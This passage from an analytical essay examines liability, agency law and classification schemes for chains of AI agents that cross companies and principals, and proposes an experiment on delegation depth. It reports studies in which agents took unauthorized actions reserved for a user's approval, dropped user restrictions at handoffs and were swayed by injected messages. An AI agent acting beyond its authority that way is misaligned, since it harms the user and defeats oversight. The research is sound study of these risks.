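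The package-holiday rule shows that the first option can work between companies. The organiser is liable to the traveller for failures by airlines and hotels it doesn't run, and then seeks compensation from the supplier at fault. This gives the traveller one company to claim against and the organiser a reason to choose reliable suppliers. The organiser can also spread the cost of failures across all its customers.

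But B can't assume liability, because it has no money. Its owner has to accept the liability beforehand, by contract or under a legal rule, and may not be able to afford it. Suppose the agency earns €6 from each insurance sale, and one policy in 10,000 has a fault that leaves a customer with a hospital bill of €100,000. The expected cost is €10 per policy, so the agency would lose money on the average sale if it accepted full downstream liability. It would have to charge more, buy insurance of its own, stop selling policies or ask for approval every time. A small agency that accepted the liability without insurance might go bankrupt after one serious case, leaving the customer with little compensation.

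If agents often stop to ask Ana for approval, she loses much of the benefit of delegating and may start approving requests without reading them. If her approval transfers liability to her, and agents reworded the question before it reached her, she could also be responsible for a risk she never understood.

The location of firebreaks also matters. A firebreak at every handoff would make C stop before using D, even though the insurer is already responsible for both. Placing firebreaks only where a new company becomes responsible for an irreversible action would avoid that. It would also give each company a reason to learn what happens further down the chain, since it can't price a risk without knowing something about the businesses taking it.

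### Liability for whoever can control the risk

Another approach makes the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose 2% of travellers end up with an unwanted €60 policy, so the average loss is €1.20 per trip. A precaution that costs $c$ per trip and prevents a share $p$ of that loss produces a net saving of

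$$1.20p-c.$$

The assistant company could make A quote Ana's condition word for word, or the insurer could ask Ana to confirm the purchase. If we invent the costs and assume that the precautions work independently, the comparison might look like this.

| Precaution | Cost per trip | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotes the condition | €0.05 | 60% | €0.67 |
| The insurer asks Ana | €0.40 | 95% | €0.74 |
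| Both | €0.45 | 98% | €0.73 |

On these figures, the insurer should bear the loss, because that would give it a reason to ask her. If the insurer's check cost €0.50 instead, its saving would fall to €0.64 and the assistant company would be the better choice. A court would rarely have such precise figures, and the companies have reasons to keep their costs private or to exaggerate them. The cheapest precaution might also change whenever a company updates its model.

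A general rule can remove the need to work out who is responsible in every case. For example, it could make the company that charges a customer responsible for checking that the customer agreed. But a rule that puts the whole loss on one company can make the others careless. If the insurer always pays, the assistant company has less reason to stop A from weakening Ana's condition, unless the insurer can recover part of the loss from the assistant company.

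In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an AI agent may use a person's online account. In their economic model, the platform's power to block an agent discourages the user and the agent's provider from investing in it, because they could lose access after paying to set it up. But if the user has complete control, the provider spends too little on safety because it doesn't bear all the costs of a mistake.

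Under the proposed system of certified delegation, a platform couldn't refuse an agent just because it is automated, as long as the agent had the user's explicit permission and met standards for revocation, auditing, data use and security. Ana's airline, for example, would have to let A use her account if A were certified, but could block A if it ignored her withdrawal of permission.

Zhang and Xu support the idea with simulations, which illustrate their model but don't estimate the effects on any real platform. The model has one user, one agent provider and one platform, so it doesn't cover A's use of B or B's use of C. A certificate for A would reveal little about the insurer. Requiring a certificate from everyone could address that, but it would favour large companies if certification were expensive.

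### Agency law as a design guide

Some legal scholars want to treat software agents more like human ones. Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software, because the incentives and penalties that influence people don't work on it. They propose using agency law to specify the harms engineers should prevent. For example, the rule that an agent must stay within its authority becomes a requirement to limit which actions the software can take.

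They rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A travel agent's software can request a booking, but the airline's server can reject it. They also want value alignment, the training that makes a model's behaviour fit people's aims, to include a duty to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. Finally, they want an agent to explain its plans before it acts and its actions afterwards, so that the user can stop a mistake or try to reverse it.

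Controls on the agents could prevent Ana's loss without a court having to decide who was at fault. If A showed Ana its message to B before sending it, she could see that it said only that she "would like to hear" about non-refundable items, and correct it. An API could also require evidence of her approval before C charged her. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls may restrain an AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human one.

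However, the insurer's server won't check Ana's condition unless the insurer has agreed to. Good design also doesn't determine who pays when a control fails. Companies still need contracts and liability rules for those cases, including ones where every system worked as its owner intended.

The duty of loyalty is also hard to apply at principal crossings. Ana would be better protected if A were more loyal, but greater loyalty from B would benefit the travel agency. Agency law deals with this partly by requiring anyone who acts for several principals in one transaction to tell each of them about the others and about any facts that could reasonably affect their judgment. Engineers could build that duty into B for the steps it performs in Ana's name, but B would have to detect when it was no longer acting only for the agency.

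## What existing classifications record about depth and ownership

An engineer who wants B to detect when it stops acting only for the travel agency needs a description of the system that records which agent acts for whom. Published classifications of multi-agent systems often have no category for this. Many make the single-principal assumption, that all the agents in a system serve one user or organisation. The assumption holds for C and D, which both serve the insurer, and for a programming tool that splits a job among copies of one model, but it fails when A hands work to B.

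### How the assumption gets in

An author can make the assumption when defining the field. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes agents "working together to complete established tasks" and sorts decision-making methods into five groups: rules, game theory, evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning (in which agents learn by trial and error) and language models. The definition takes the task as given and leaves out who set it and whether every agent answers to them. For a team of rescue robots, the answer is usually obvious. A and B also work together on an established task, Ana's trip, but B may earn more if the trip costs more.

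*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the single-user assumption to how developers train language models. Training data usually gives each message one of three roles: system (standing instructions), user or assistant. When three people take part in a conversation, developers typically put all their messages in the user role, with a name in front of each. Training on human feedback then usually reduces people's preferences to one score per answer, so the score can't record that an answer was good for one user and bad for another.

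The leading models among the 26 tested often failed to keep their priorities stable when users gave conflicting instructions, and disclosed more private information as conversations went on. The tests don't establish that the single-role format caused these failures, because every model received its input in that format.

### Rank, model and owner

When Händler published *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* in 2023, the existing taxonomies of multi-agent systems predated language models. He rates a system on autonomy and alignment, with three levels for each. At the three autonomy levels, agents follow fixed rules, adapt within a framework, or organise themselves. At the three alignment levels, the designers set the limits in advance, the user sets them before a run, or the user sets them during it. He applies both scales to 12 aspects of a system, such as how it splits up a task and how its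 agents communicate. Each aspect has nine possible ratings, so there are $9^{12}$, or about 282 billion, combinations.

All of these combinations describe agents pursuing a goal typed in by a user. The scheme includes the user and the system's designers, but not another party with its own goal, such as a travel agency. Händler mentions "decomposition depth", meaning how far a system breaks a task down, as something designers or users might control, but his alignment scale records only who can set that limit. Two systems whose users can change the limit before each run get the same rating, even if one stops after two levels and the other after ten.

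Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, deals directly with agents in layers. His five axes are:

- control, from one leader to none;
- information flow, which can go up, down or sideways;
- roles, which can be fixed or emerge as the agents work;
- timescale, from agents that all decide at the same pace to separate layers for slow planning and fast reaction;
- communication links, which can be fixed or changing.

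Moore's examples differ in depth. One power grid has a city agent above neighbourhood agents, another has three layers, and he notes that a hierarchy might grow deeper or shallower as its workload changes. His classification has no axis for the number of layers or for ownership, although he mentions agents from different organisations when he discusses electricity markets, where every participant follows the same bidding procedure.

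An agent's place in a hierarchy doesn't reliably show who owns it. C directs D, and the insurer owns both. A comes before B in the chain, but B isn't A's subordinate. Moore classes the Contract Net protocol as centralised because a manager hands out the tasks. That label fits Smith's original network, where no chain crossed between owners, but it would fit equally well if A invited bids from rival travel agencies it didn't control.

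A variety of models is also easy to mistake for a variety of owners. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) sorts language-model systems by control (centralised, decentralised or mixed), by how the agents collaborate (for example, by dividing up a task, criticising one another's work or bidding for jobs) and by "agent homogeneity". A system is homogeneous if all its agents run on the same language model, heterogeneous if they run on different ones, and hybrid if it combines language models with other kinds of software agent.

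A heterogeneous system can have a single owner. In *MALBO*, Sabbatella (2025) searched for the best way to assign different models to roles in a research team, including a manager and a web-search agent. Some mixed teams cost up to 65.8% less than single-model teams, with no loss of top performance. One person chose every model and could have replaced any of them. Conversely, the assistant company and the travel agency might rent the same model from the same developer. Bădică and colleagues' scheme would then class A and B as homogeneous, although they have different owners and principals.

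*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) separates closed groups of agents, built in one programming framework under central control, from agents that collaborate across frameworks. A change of framework often coincides with a change of company, but the insurer could build C in one framework and D in another. Two companies with no reason to trust each other could also use the same framework.

### Schemes that deal with owners or principals

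In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. They distinguish these systems by five features: who can communicate with whom, how goals are divided, how agents exchange information, what each agent specialises in, and whether agents remember past work. From these they derive four typical settings: a single agent, a central orchestrator with specialist delegates, a swarm working on a shared problem, and a set of departmental agents with lasting jobs.

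One example from Reid and colleagues is structured like a delegation chain. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The procurement agent relies on the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the materials needed, and the error continues into production planning. The mistake hurts everyone in the example. If the procurement agent belonged to a supplier instead, the supplier would profit from the larger order and have less reason to question it. Reid and colleagues leave separately governed agents to future work.

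They also show that agents with the same owner may still have different goals. Their fourth setting includes personnel, finance and IT agents that may compete for shared resources, and "mixed motives" is one of the six types of failure they analyse. Assuming a single principal can therefore hide conflicts even when the agents formally have only one.

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption but keep a single agent. They distinguish one principal from several, and give each user a role, a level of authority from 1 to 10 and some private information. With one principal, the agent looks for the action $a$ with the highest value $u(a)$. With $N$ principals, it has to solve

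$$\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a),$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the action's value to user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's priority. A set of rules limits which actions are allowed, for instance by forbidding the agent to reveal salaries to an engineer.

Someone outside the calculation has to choose the weights $w_i$. In an office, the employer can rank the chief executive above the engineer, but no one has the authority to decide how much the travel agency's profit should count against Ana's budget. When no one has that authority, according to *MPAC*, the principals must reach an agreement, apply an arbitration policy they settled beforehand, or go to an arbiter they both accept. Yang and colleagues study one shared agent, so their formulation has no handoffs and therefore no depth.

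Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, start from agents that different parties own. They argue that surveys of language-model teams have concentrated on how agents cooperate, and have neglected how independently owned agents identify one another, delegate permissions and assign responsibility. Their own scheme has five dimensions of trust:

- whether an agent's identity, ownership and abilities are what it claims;
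- whether it stays within its permissions, including over several handoffs;
- whether others can trace its information to a source;
- whether the group can withstand dishonest or incompetent members;
- whether someone can settle payments and assign responsibility afterwards.

This classification comes closest to covering both ownership and depth, but its five dimensions are categories of problems rather than measurements of a system. Ana's chain raises all five problems, and so would a chain with twice as many companies, so the dimensions don't distinguish between the two.

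*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classifies individual links by whether they are within an organisation, between organisations, or to agents on the open web, which may not be subject to any governance. A's links to T and B would fall in the same category because both are between organisations, even though T works for Ana and B doesn't.

### Schemes for delegation itself

Tomašev and colleagues propose seven axes for describing a delegation. The delegator and the delegatee can each be human or AI. The task has 11 characteristics, including its complexity, its cost, how easily someone can check the result and whether its effects can be undone. Granularity is how broad the request is, and autonomy is how freely the delegatee may pursue it. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. Reciprocity covers cases where two agents delegate to each other.

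All the handoffs in Ana's chain get the same entry, AI to AI, on the delegator and delegatee axes. Granularity is the closest axis to depth, since a delegatee with a broad request may have to split it further, but one agent can also carry out a broad request alone. Tomašev and colleagues discuss longer chains and agents that act for different organisations, but they don't make either an axis.

They also list four choices open to an agent with a task: do it alone, use a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows, use another agent it has learned to trust, or try an unfamiliar one. These choices require different amounts of effort for negotiating and monitoring. The list mostly tracks how familiar the other agent is, not who owns it. Even if A had used B for a hundred trips and knew its work well, B would still be selling for the agency.

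Some definitions fix the depth in advance. Rauba and colleagues define a delegated system as one agent that divides a task among others and combines their results, which gives a depth of 1. Under this definition, Ana's chain is three separate systems, and the fact that they belong to one trip has to be recorded elsewhere.

*Overlaying Governance* is the exception, because depth has a category of its own. It lists six types of delegation:

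- full, in which the agent can do anything the delegator can;
- scoped, which covers only some actions or resources;
- conditional, which applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside a company's network;
- depth-bounded, which limits how many times agents may pass the authority on;
- temporal, which expires or starts at a set time;
- group, which needs the approval of several principals, such as two directors out of three.

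These types can overlap. Temporal delegation is a special case of conditional delegation, and a delegation can be scoped and conditional at once. The depth bound limits how far a delegation may go but doesn't record how far it went. With a bound of 5, a chain that stops at B and one that continues to D have the same type. The framework's database stores each link between delegator and delegatee, so an auditor could count the links, but the permission check requires only that a valid chain exist.

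In group delegation, several principals jointly approve one grant of authority, but Ana and the travel agency don't jointly approve anything when A engages B. The proposed architecture also places the component that decides permissions in a single trust domain, which the three companies would first have to agree on.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Owners and principals | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Händler | Levels of autonomy and alignment for 12 aspects of a system | A user's goal for all agents; no entry for owners | Who may limit task splitting, and when |
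| Moore | Control, information flow, roles, timescale, communication links | Different organisations in the discussion only | Layers in the examples, no count |
| Bădică and colleagues | Control, form of collaboration, same or different models | No entry | No entry |
| Reid and colleagues | Connections, goals, communication, specialisation, memory | One organisation throughout, by stated assumption | No separate entry |
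| Yang and colleagues | One principal or several, with each user's authority | Principals, but not owners | One agent, so no handoffs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five dimensions of trust | Ownership as part of identity | Several handoffs as a source of risk, no count |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Delegator, delegatee, task, granularity, autonomy, monitoring, reciprocity | Only whether each party is human or AI | Chains in the discussion only |
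| *Overlaying Governance* | Full, scoped, conditional, depth-bounded, temporal and group delegation | Several principals as joint approvers | The permitted maximum |

### Different risks in the same cell

Suppose the assistant company handles Ana's whole trip itself. It sets up four agents that do the same jobs as A, B, C and D, in the same order, and all four work for Ana. They buy her flights, hotel and insurance through ordinary websites. Assume also that every agent in both versions runs on the same model and reports back only when it finishes, and that no agent oversees the whole job.

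Both versions would fall in the same cell of Bădică and colleagues' scheme, with decentralised control, a divided task and homogeneous agents. Händler's ratings can also be the same for both, because Ana may set the same preferences before the trip and the agents may have the same freedom to adapt. On Tomašev and colleagues' axes, each handoff is from AI to AI, with the same kind of task and event-triggered monitoring.

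But if Ana cancels in the in-house version, the assistant company can stop all four agents at once, whereas in the original chain it can stop only A. It can also check every payment against her original request and read the full log afterwards, and none of its agents earns a commission for ignoring her condition about refunds. However, a fault in the company's systems could disable every safeguard together. Both versions have a depth of 3, so counting handoffs wouldn't distinguish them either.

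Schemes that record whether agents have different owners or principals have the opposite problem, because they can classify chains of different lengths the same way. Suppose the travel agency sells insurance from its own stock and B issues the policy itself, so the chain ends at B. Both this chain and the original, longer one are open networks in Zhu and colleagues' sense, and *MPAC* would call both multi-principal. In the shorter chain, Ana's medical details stop at a company that has a contract with her assistant's owner. In the original, they go on to an insurer that that owner has no contract with and may not know about, and B has to restate her condition about refunds to C.

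## Whether depth and crossings should be explicit dimensions

A classification could separate all of these chains by recording three more numbers: delegation depth, ownership crossings and principal crossings. But somebody has to find the value of every added dimension for each system. Händler's scheme already allows about 282 billion combinations, so a difference between two systems isn't enough reason to add a dimension.

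### Four tests

The four tests below are a proposal, not an established standard. A dimension belongs in a classification if:

1. two people who code the same system independently give it the same value;
2. real systems have different values;
3. the value helps to predict something that existing dimensions miss;
4. the value stays the same for long enough to be worth recording.

Raw agreement can make the first test look easier than it is. Suppose nine in ten systems have no crossing. Two coders who each answer "no" at random for 90% of systems will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

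$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If the coders agree on 91% of systems and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)=0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Nobody seems to have published a kappa for depth or crossings. For comparison, Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 for raters who read MasDrift's records and judged whether a user's restriction had survived.

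**Depth.** Two coders with a full log of Ana's chain should agree that its depth is 3, as long as neither counts Ana's own request to A. MasDrift's peer networks are harder to code, because an agent could return the task to a peer that had already held it, and coders might disagree about whether that is a new handoff. Depth varies, from 0 for an agent that works alone to 3 for Ana's chain, though nobody seems to have measured how common each value is. Its biggest weakness as a dimension is that it can change from run to run. *Overlaying Governance* points out that agents can discover and engage other agents while they work, so designers can't fix the system's boundary in advance. C might use D for one customer's passport and check the next one itself, so depth describes a particular run better than a product.

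Ownership crossings are easier to code than depth, partly because B's Agent Card lists its provider. Coders may still disagree when several companies share control, for instance if a cloud provider can shut down the model that T runs on. Simulations need a separate rule. In ConVerse, the benchmark in which an assistant deals with a service provider's agent, one research team ran both agents, so the ownership crossing is fictional. Real systems do vary on this dimension, since some companies use A2A between their own departments and others use it with partners. A crossing between two companies is fairly stable, but the total for a chain changes whenever an agent picks a new supplier.

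Principal crossings are probably the hardest of the three to code. B acts for the agency when it sells Ana a room, but for Ana when it accepts a car-hire contract in her name, so the same pair of agents can have a principal crossing at one step and none at the next. Coders would have to read contracts as well as logs. Principal crossings do vary between real handoffs, though, since A's handoff to B has one and its handoff to T doesn't.

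The third test, prediction, needs more evidence than the others.

### The case for recording them

MasDrift provides the most direct evidence for making depth an explicit dimension. The share of tasks with an unauthorized action rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement without branches or tools. A model rewrote a brief containing 12 facts, including deadlines and prohibitions, for the next agent, which saw only the new version. This was done six times in a row. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the final message preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on its format. Between the first message and the sixth, the share of facts preserved fell by 21.8 percentage points in free prose and by 4.7 in a format with fixed fields. Longer chains did lose more information here, even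 though each agent only had to copy the facts accurately.

The law supports making crossings an explicit dimension more strongly than experiments do. Article 28 of the GDPR probably requires authorisation when the translation company passes on Ana's data, but not when the travel agency does. Both companies are one handoff from A and neither owns A, so depth and ownership can't explain the difference. The principal crossing comes much closer to explaining it. C's handoff to D makes the chain deeper without adding another company that answers to Ana. No source seems to draw this conclusion about classification, but it follows from the legal rules.

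Paliskara and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of separate principals without lengthening the delegation chain, and the gap they found varied greatly. In their simulated clinic, a booking succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got another. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 56.9% of the time, while a single coordinator succeeded 92.6% of the time. When the facts arrived in one call, the rates were 92.8% and 96.8%, respectively. Using separate agents also changes the number of agents and what information each one has, so the gap isn't purely an effect of separate principals.

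Several access-control designs already count handoffs:

- In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), the first token sets a maximum depth, and any longer chain is invalid.
- Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, also sets a maximum, and each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming itself and its delegatee. A service can therefore count the handoffs that took place as well as the number allowed.
- *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) lists every step from the original user onwards, with the organisation that issued or validated it, and lets a service reject chains above a chosen length.

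Prakash tested 600 attacks and found two kinds that only the chained design caught, one of which was exceeding the permitted depth. These proposals show that software can count handoffs when every agent cooperates, but not that a chain with five handoffs is riskier than one with two. SPKI's designers dropped their own numerical limit.

### Is depth the cause?

MasDrift can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of agents, handoffs and tool calls. Unauthorized actions were rare in its peer networks, even though these allowed up to six handoffs and some runs may have been deeper than the three-level trees. This gives some reason to doubt that depth leads to unauthorized actions, but it doesn't refute the idea, because the published results don't show how many handoffs the peers made.

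A supporter of making depth an explicit dimension can reply that confounding doesn't show that depth has no effect, and that a chain without branches can isolate the effect. But experiments at a fixed depth show how much other things matter. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to sequences of language-model calls. Every stage could see the original problem in one version, while each later stage saw only the previous stage's output in the other. The "tax" is the accuracy lost in the second version.

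For one model, Gemma 3 12B, rewriting the instruction for one stage of a three-stage sequence moved the tax from 4.5 to 36.5 points. The worst instruction asked for a list of the quantities and the question. Also asking for the relationships between the quantities cut the tax to 7.0 points. Every version had two handoffs, so depth can't explain the difference. The tax in Ana's chain could vary as much if the agency reworded its instructions for B, but nobody has measured that.

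Another argument against making depth an explicit dimension is that most of the information losses in MasDrift began at the first handoff, which makes later handoffs look less important. Xu and colleagues answer that additional levels add more agents that can act after a restriction has been lost. Depth could then predict harmful actions without predicting information loss.

Zeng's results suggest a different answer for chains that cross between owners. When the relay used a strong model, most of the small loss came from converting the brief into the required format, not from copying it afterwards. Agents inside one company can keep using the same format, but B has to turn A's request into something the insurer accepts. Each ownership crossing might therefore cause another loss like the one at the first handoff. No experiment seems to have tested this inference, which supports counting crossings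 more than counting depth.

### Is the weakest model a better measure?

When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every position in MasDrift's trees, unauthorized actions occurred in 0.0%, 1.5% and 1.0% of tasks at depths of one, two and three levels. Zeng's strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six rewritings. If depth barely affects strong models, it may be more useful to record which models a chain contains than how deep it is.

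*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, a lead agent relied on another agent to read stored documents, some of which contained planted errors. When both agents used the same strong model, the error rate was the same as when that model worked alone. When the reading agent used a weaker model, errors increased, and more so as the gap between the models widened. The effect never appeared when the documents had no planted errors, in 180 facts for each product tested.

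But a strong lead doesn't protect a chain if weaker agents do the work. When Sol led Nano agents in MasDrift, the rates at the three depths were 2.7%, 32.0% and 39.5%. A company can look up which models its own agents use and record the weakest, but the assistant company can't easily do that for the agency's and the insurer's agents.

The number of outside companies might then stand in for the missing information. Suppose each one independently has a 20% chance of using a weak model. The probability that a chain with $n$ of them contains at least one weak model is

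$$1-0.8^n,$$

or 20% for one company and 49% for three. No source makes this argument for counting companies, and it depends on their keeping their models secret. If the agency and the insurer disclosed them, the count would add little.

### Can a longer chain be safer?

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) found that the influence of an injected message faded along a chain of agents judging political material in Traditional Chinese.

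The 32 cases concerned 31 legislators and a mayor. The attacker's message did less harm at greater depth. It shifted the agents' position by 0.177 at the first hop, 0.106 at the second and 0.078 at the third, as later agents moved back towards what their own evidence supported.

Zeng found the opposite for a planted error. After a wrong name entered the small model's messages, it survived three more rewritings in 83% to 100% of chains, probably because Zeng's agents had only the previous message and so nothing could reveal the mistake. If so, it matters whether later agents can check what they receive against another source. Re-anchoring provides such a check by comparing an action with Ana's original request. Fading isn't always good, because Ana's condition about refunds could fade along with an attacker's message.

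### Hidden, changing and branching chains

A sees only its own task with B, so a coder at the assistant company has to record the depth as "at least 1". Prakash notes that A2A itself doesn't record the delegation for an audit. A lower bound is better than a guess, because Ana can tell from it that her data may have gone further. A can also see the first ownership crossing, even if every later one is hidden.

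Depth can also change during a run. Under *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what a person has authorised, a long session can use up its permitted handoffs, and the person can then authorise a new token that refers to the old one. A coder who reads only the latest token could miss the earlier part of the chain. Recording the greatest depth reached, with the dates of the run, would avoid this but would require logs from the whole session.

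A single number also doesn't show branching. A line of four agents and MasDrift's 15-agent tree both have a depth of 3, but the line has 3 handoffs and the tree has at least 14 if every agent receives work. Delegation paths can also merge, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, for instance if B and T both use the same payment agent. Recording the total number of handoffs beside the depth would distinguish the line from the tree, but it wouldn't show which agents draw on the same budget.

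### Four alternatives

**Permitted depth** is the greatest number of handoffs the rules allow. A company can record it before a run, and it stays the same when agents choose different suppliers. *Bounded Agents*, for example, fixes it at the start of a session. *AgentCap* (2026) is more flexible. It requires a rule for every handoff that names the delegating and receiving agent types, and each rule has its own maximum depth. A company could define "our agent" and "outside agent" as types, then allow long chains internally and only one handoff outside. That use is an inference, but it would partly answer SPKI's old objection that a number doesn't control who receives a permission. However, permitted depth doesn't record how far a chain went.

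**A yes/no mark for any crossing** needs much less information. It stays at "yes" if B adds another supplier, so it is more stable than a count. But a chain that crosses one boundary gets the same mark as a chain that crosses four. T and B also get the same mark, unless ownership and principal crossings are marked separately.

**A description of the whole graph** keeps the branches. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three linked descriptions: who can send messages to whom, which groups can authorise an action, and which agents can request it. In its example, an expense payment needs signatures from two of three people. An agent may deliver the approval without being able to sign it or make the payment. The description also shows that an attacker would have to compromise two signers to produce valid approval for a false claim.

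Experiments by Zhu, Chen and colleagues give a reason to keep message routes separate from message content. When the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, defined as at least 10 points with a confidence interval excluding zero. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, results depended on the model. Under one authorisation rule, the difference between two routes in how often the system acted on a false claim ranged from −33.3 points for GPT-5.4 to +6.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The routes differed in several ways, and the researchers didn't test every combination of route, authority and access. Full graphs are also hard to compare, and no company in Ana's chain could draw her full graph.

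**Recording what survives each handoff** looks directly at the thing depth is supposed to predict. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, break a restriction into four fields. Applied to Ana's condition, they might be:

| Field | Ana's condition |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Don't buy a non-refundable item yet |
| Prerequisite | Approval for that particular purchase |
| Responsible authority | Ana |
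| Permitted fallback | Look for a refundable item or ask her |

This catches damage that may not show in the final action. In one test, agents received weakened handoffs and took a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Telling them to check for authorization cut that to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still lacked an effective restriction. Restoring all four fields eliminated the forbidden actions. Agents then recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

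Sun and colleagues also tested compression over several steps, which weakened 97.2% of restrictions. This doesn't settle the argument about depth, because they changed the number of steps, the wording and the format together. Their approach also requires the full messages and a known restriction to look for. It shows only what happened to one instruction in one run, so the same system could produce a different result in another run.

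### Five systems under each coding

The table applies the three proposed dimensions and the four alternatives to five systems. In the A2A deployment, an assistant company's agent hands a task to another company's agent and sees only the status "working". In the clinic, which comes from Paliskara and colleagues, 17 to 52 agents each represent one caller and share a calendar. The count of crossings includes every branch, so T adds an ownership crossing to Ana's chain.

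| System | Depth | Ownership crossings | Principal crossings | Permitted depth | Any crossing | Graph | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chain | 3 | 3 | 2 | No limit set | Yes | 5 agents, 4 handoffs, one side branch | Condition weakened at the first handoff, lost at the second |
| MasDrift, three levels | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No | Tree of 15 agents | Restriction lost in 1.0% to 67.5% of runs, depending on the models |
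| ConVerse pair | 1 | 1 in the story | 1 | 1 | Yes | Assistant and provider's agent | Not measured |
| A2A deployment | At least 1 | At least 1 | Unknown | No limit in A2A | Yes | One visible handoff | Known only for the first message |
| Clinic team | 0 | 0 | 0 | No limit set | No | 17 to 52 agents, a shared calendar | No handoff to measure |

Ana's chain and the MasDrift tree have the same depth, but only Ana's chain crosses between companies. The yes/no mark for crossings separates the two, but it also groups Ana's chain with the ConVerse pair, where the task stops at the first provider. Sorting by permitted depth groups Ana's chain with the clinic, although only Ana's chain passes work along.

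ConVerse also shows why coders need rules about what counts as an agent. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes the benchmark as coordinating three agents, because the assistant also queries a simulated environment. A coder who counts the environment as an agent will draw a different graph, although the depth is still 1.

None of the measures based on handoffs captures the conflict of interest in the clinic. The clinic has more principals than any other system in the table, and their agents compete for the same appointments, but it scores 0 for crossings because nobody delegates to anyone else. A classification meant to cover conflicts of interest would therefore need to record the number of principals separately. This recommendation is inferred from the coding, and Paliskara and colleagues do not propose it.

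The A2A deployment might be Ana's chain as the assistant company sees it. A coder with all three companies' logs would record a depth of 3, and a coder with only A's log would record "at least 1". Both would be right, so coders should note whose logs they used whenever they record depth.

### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment seems to have varied depth and both kinds of crossing independently. The following design is a proposal for doing so.

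Every run would have four agents and three handoffs, arranged in one of three ways:

| Arrangement | Handoffs | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Star | A to B, A to C, A to D | 1 |
| Branch | A to B, B to C, A to D | 2 |
| Line | A to B, B to C, C to D | 3 |

B, C and D would each have the same tools and the same limit on tool calls in every arrangement. Depth would then vary without adding agents, handoffs or opportunities to act.

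Each arrangement would run under four conditions: one owner and one principal, separate owners only, separate principals only, and both. This gives 12 combinations. Agents with separate owners would have private logs and instructions, and couldn't inspect or stop one another. Agents with separate principals would have something to gain from ignoring the user, such as a commission on non-refundable purchases. All the agents would use the same model at first, and later runs would place a weaker model at different positions. A further set of lines would put a crossing at only one of the three handoffs, to test whether its position matters.

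The tasks could follow MasDrift, with some actions reserved for the user's approval. Researchers would record whether agents took a reserved action, whether they finished the permitted work, and which of Sun and colleagues' four fields survived each handoff. The agents would write their own messages in half of the runs, and in the other half they would receive messages the researchers had written beforehand, as in Zhu, Chen and colleagues' fixed-message test. If depth mattered only when agents wrote their own messages, rewriting would be the likely cause.

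Detecting a rise in unauthorized actions from 5% to 10% between two combinations, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, would take about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.10\times0.90)}{(0.10-0.05)^2}\approx 431$$

runs of each. Twelve combinations with two kinds of message would need about 10,300 runs per model. That is a large experiment, but MasDrift used 90,000. Testing whether depth matters more when there are crossings would take more runs than this calculation suggests.

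The analysis also has to allow for messages in the same chain depending on one another. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) met this problem in a telephone game with 15 agents per chain, and used a statistical model with a separate baseline for each chain. Here, the probability $q$ that a restriction is missing after a handoff could follow

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\beta_0+\beta_D D+\beta_O O+\beta_P P+\beta_{DO}DO+\beta_{DP}DP+u_{\text{chain}}+v_{\text{task}}.$$

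$D$ is the number of handoffs on the path so far, and $O$ and $P$ are the numbers of ownership and principal crossings on it. $\beta_{DO}$ and $\beta_{DP}$ measure how the effect of depth changes with crossings, while $u$ and $v$ allow some chains and tasks to be harder than others. Unauthorized actions have one result per run, so a similar model without the chain term could predict them.

Researchers should decide in advance how much a dimension must improve predictions on new tasks over predictions based only on the agents' models and tools. If crossings meet that standard and depth doesn't, a classification should record crossings alone. If depth helps only when a weak model is present, it is better to record the weakest model wherever someone can identify it. If neither improves predictions once researchers know which fields survived, companies with full logs should record which fields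 survived, while outsiders may still need crossings as a substitute.

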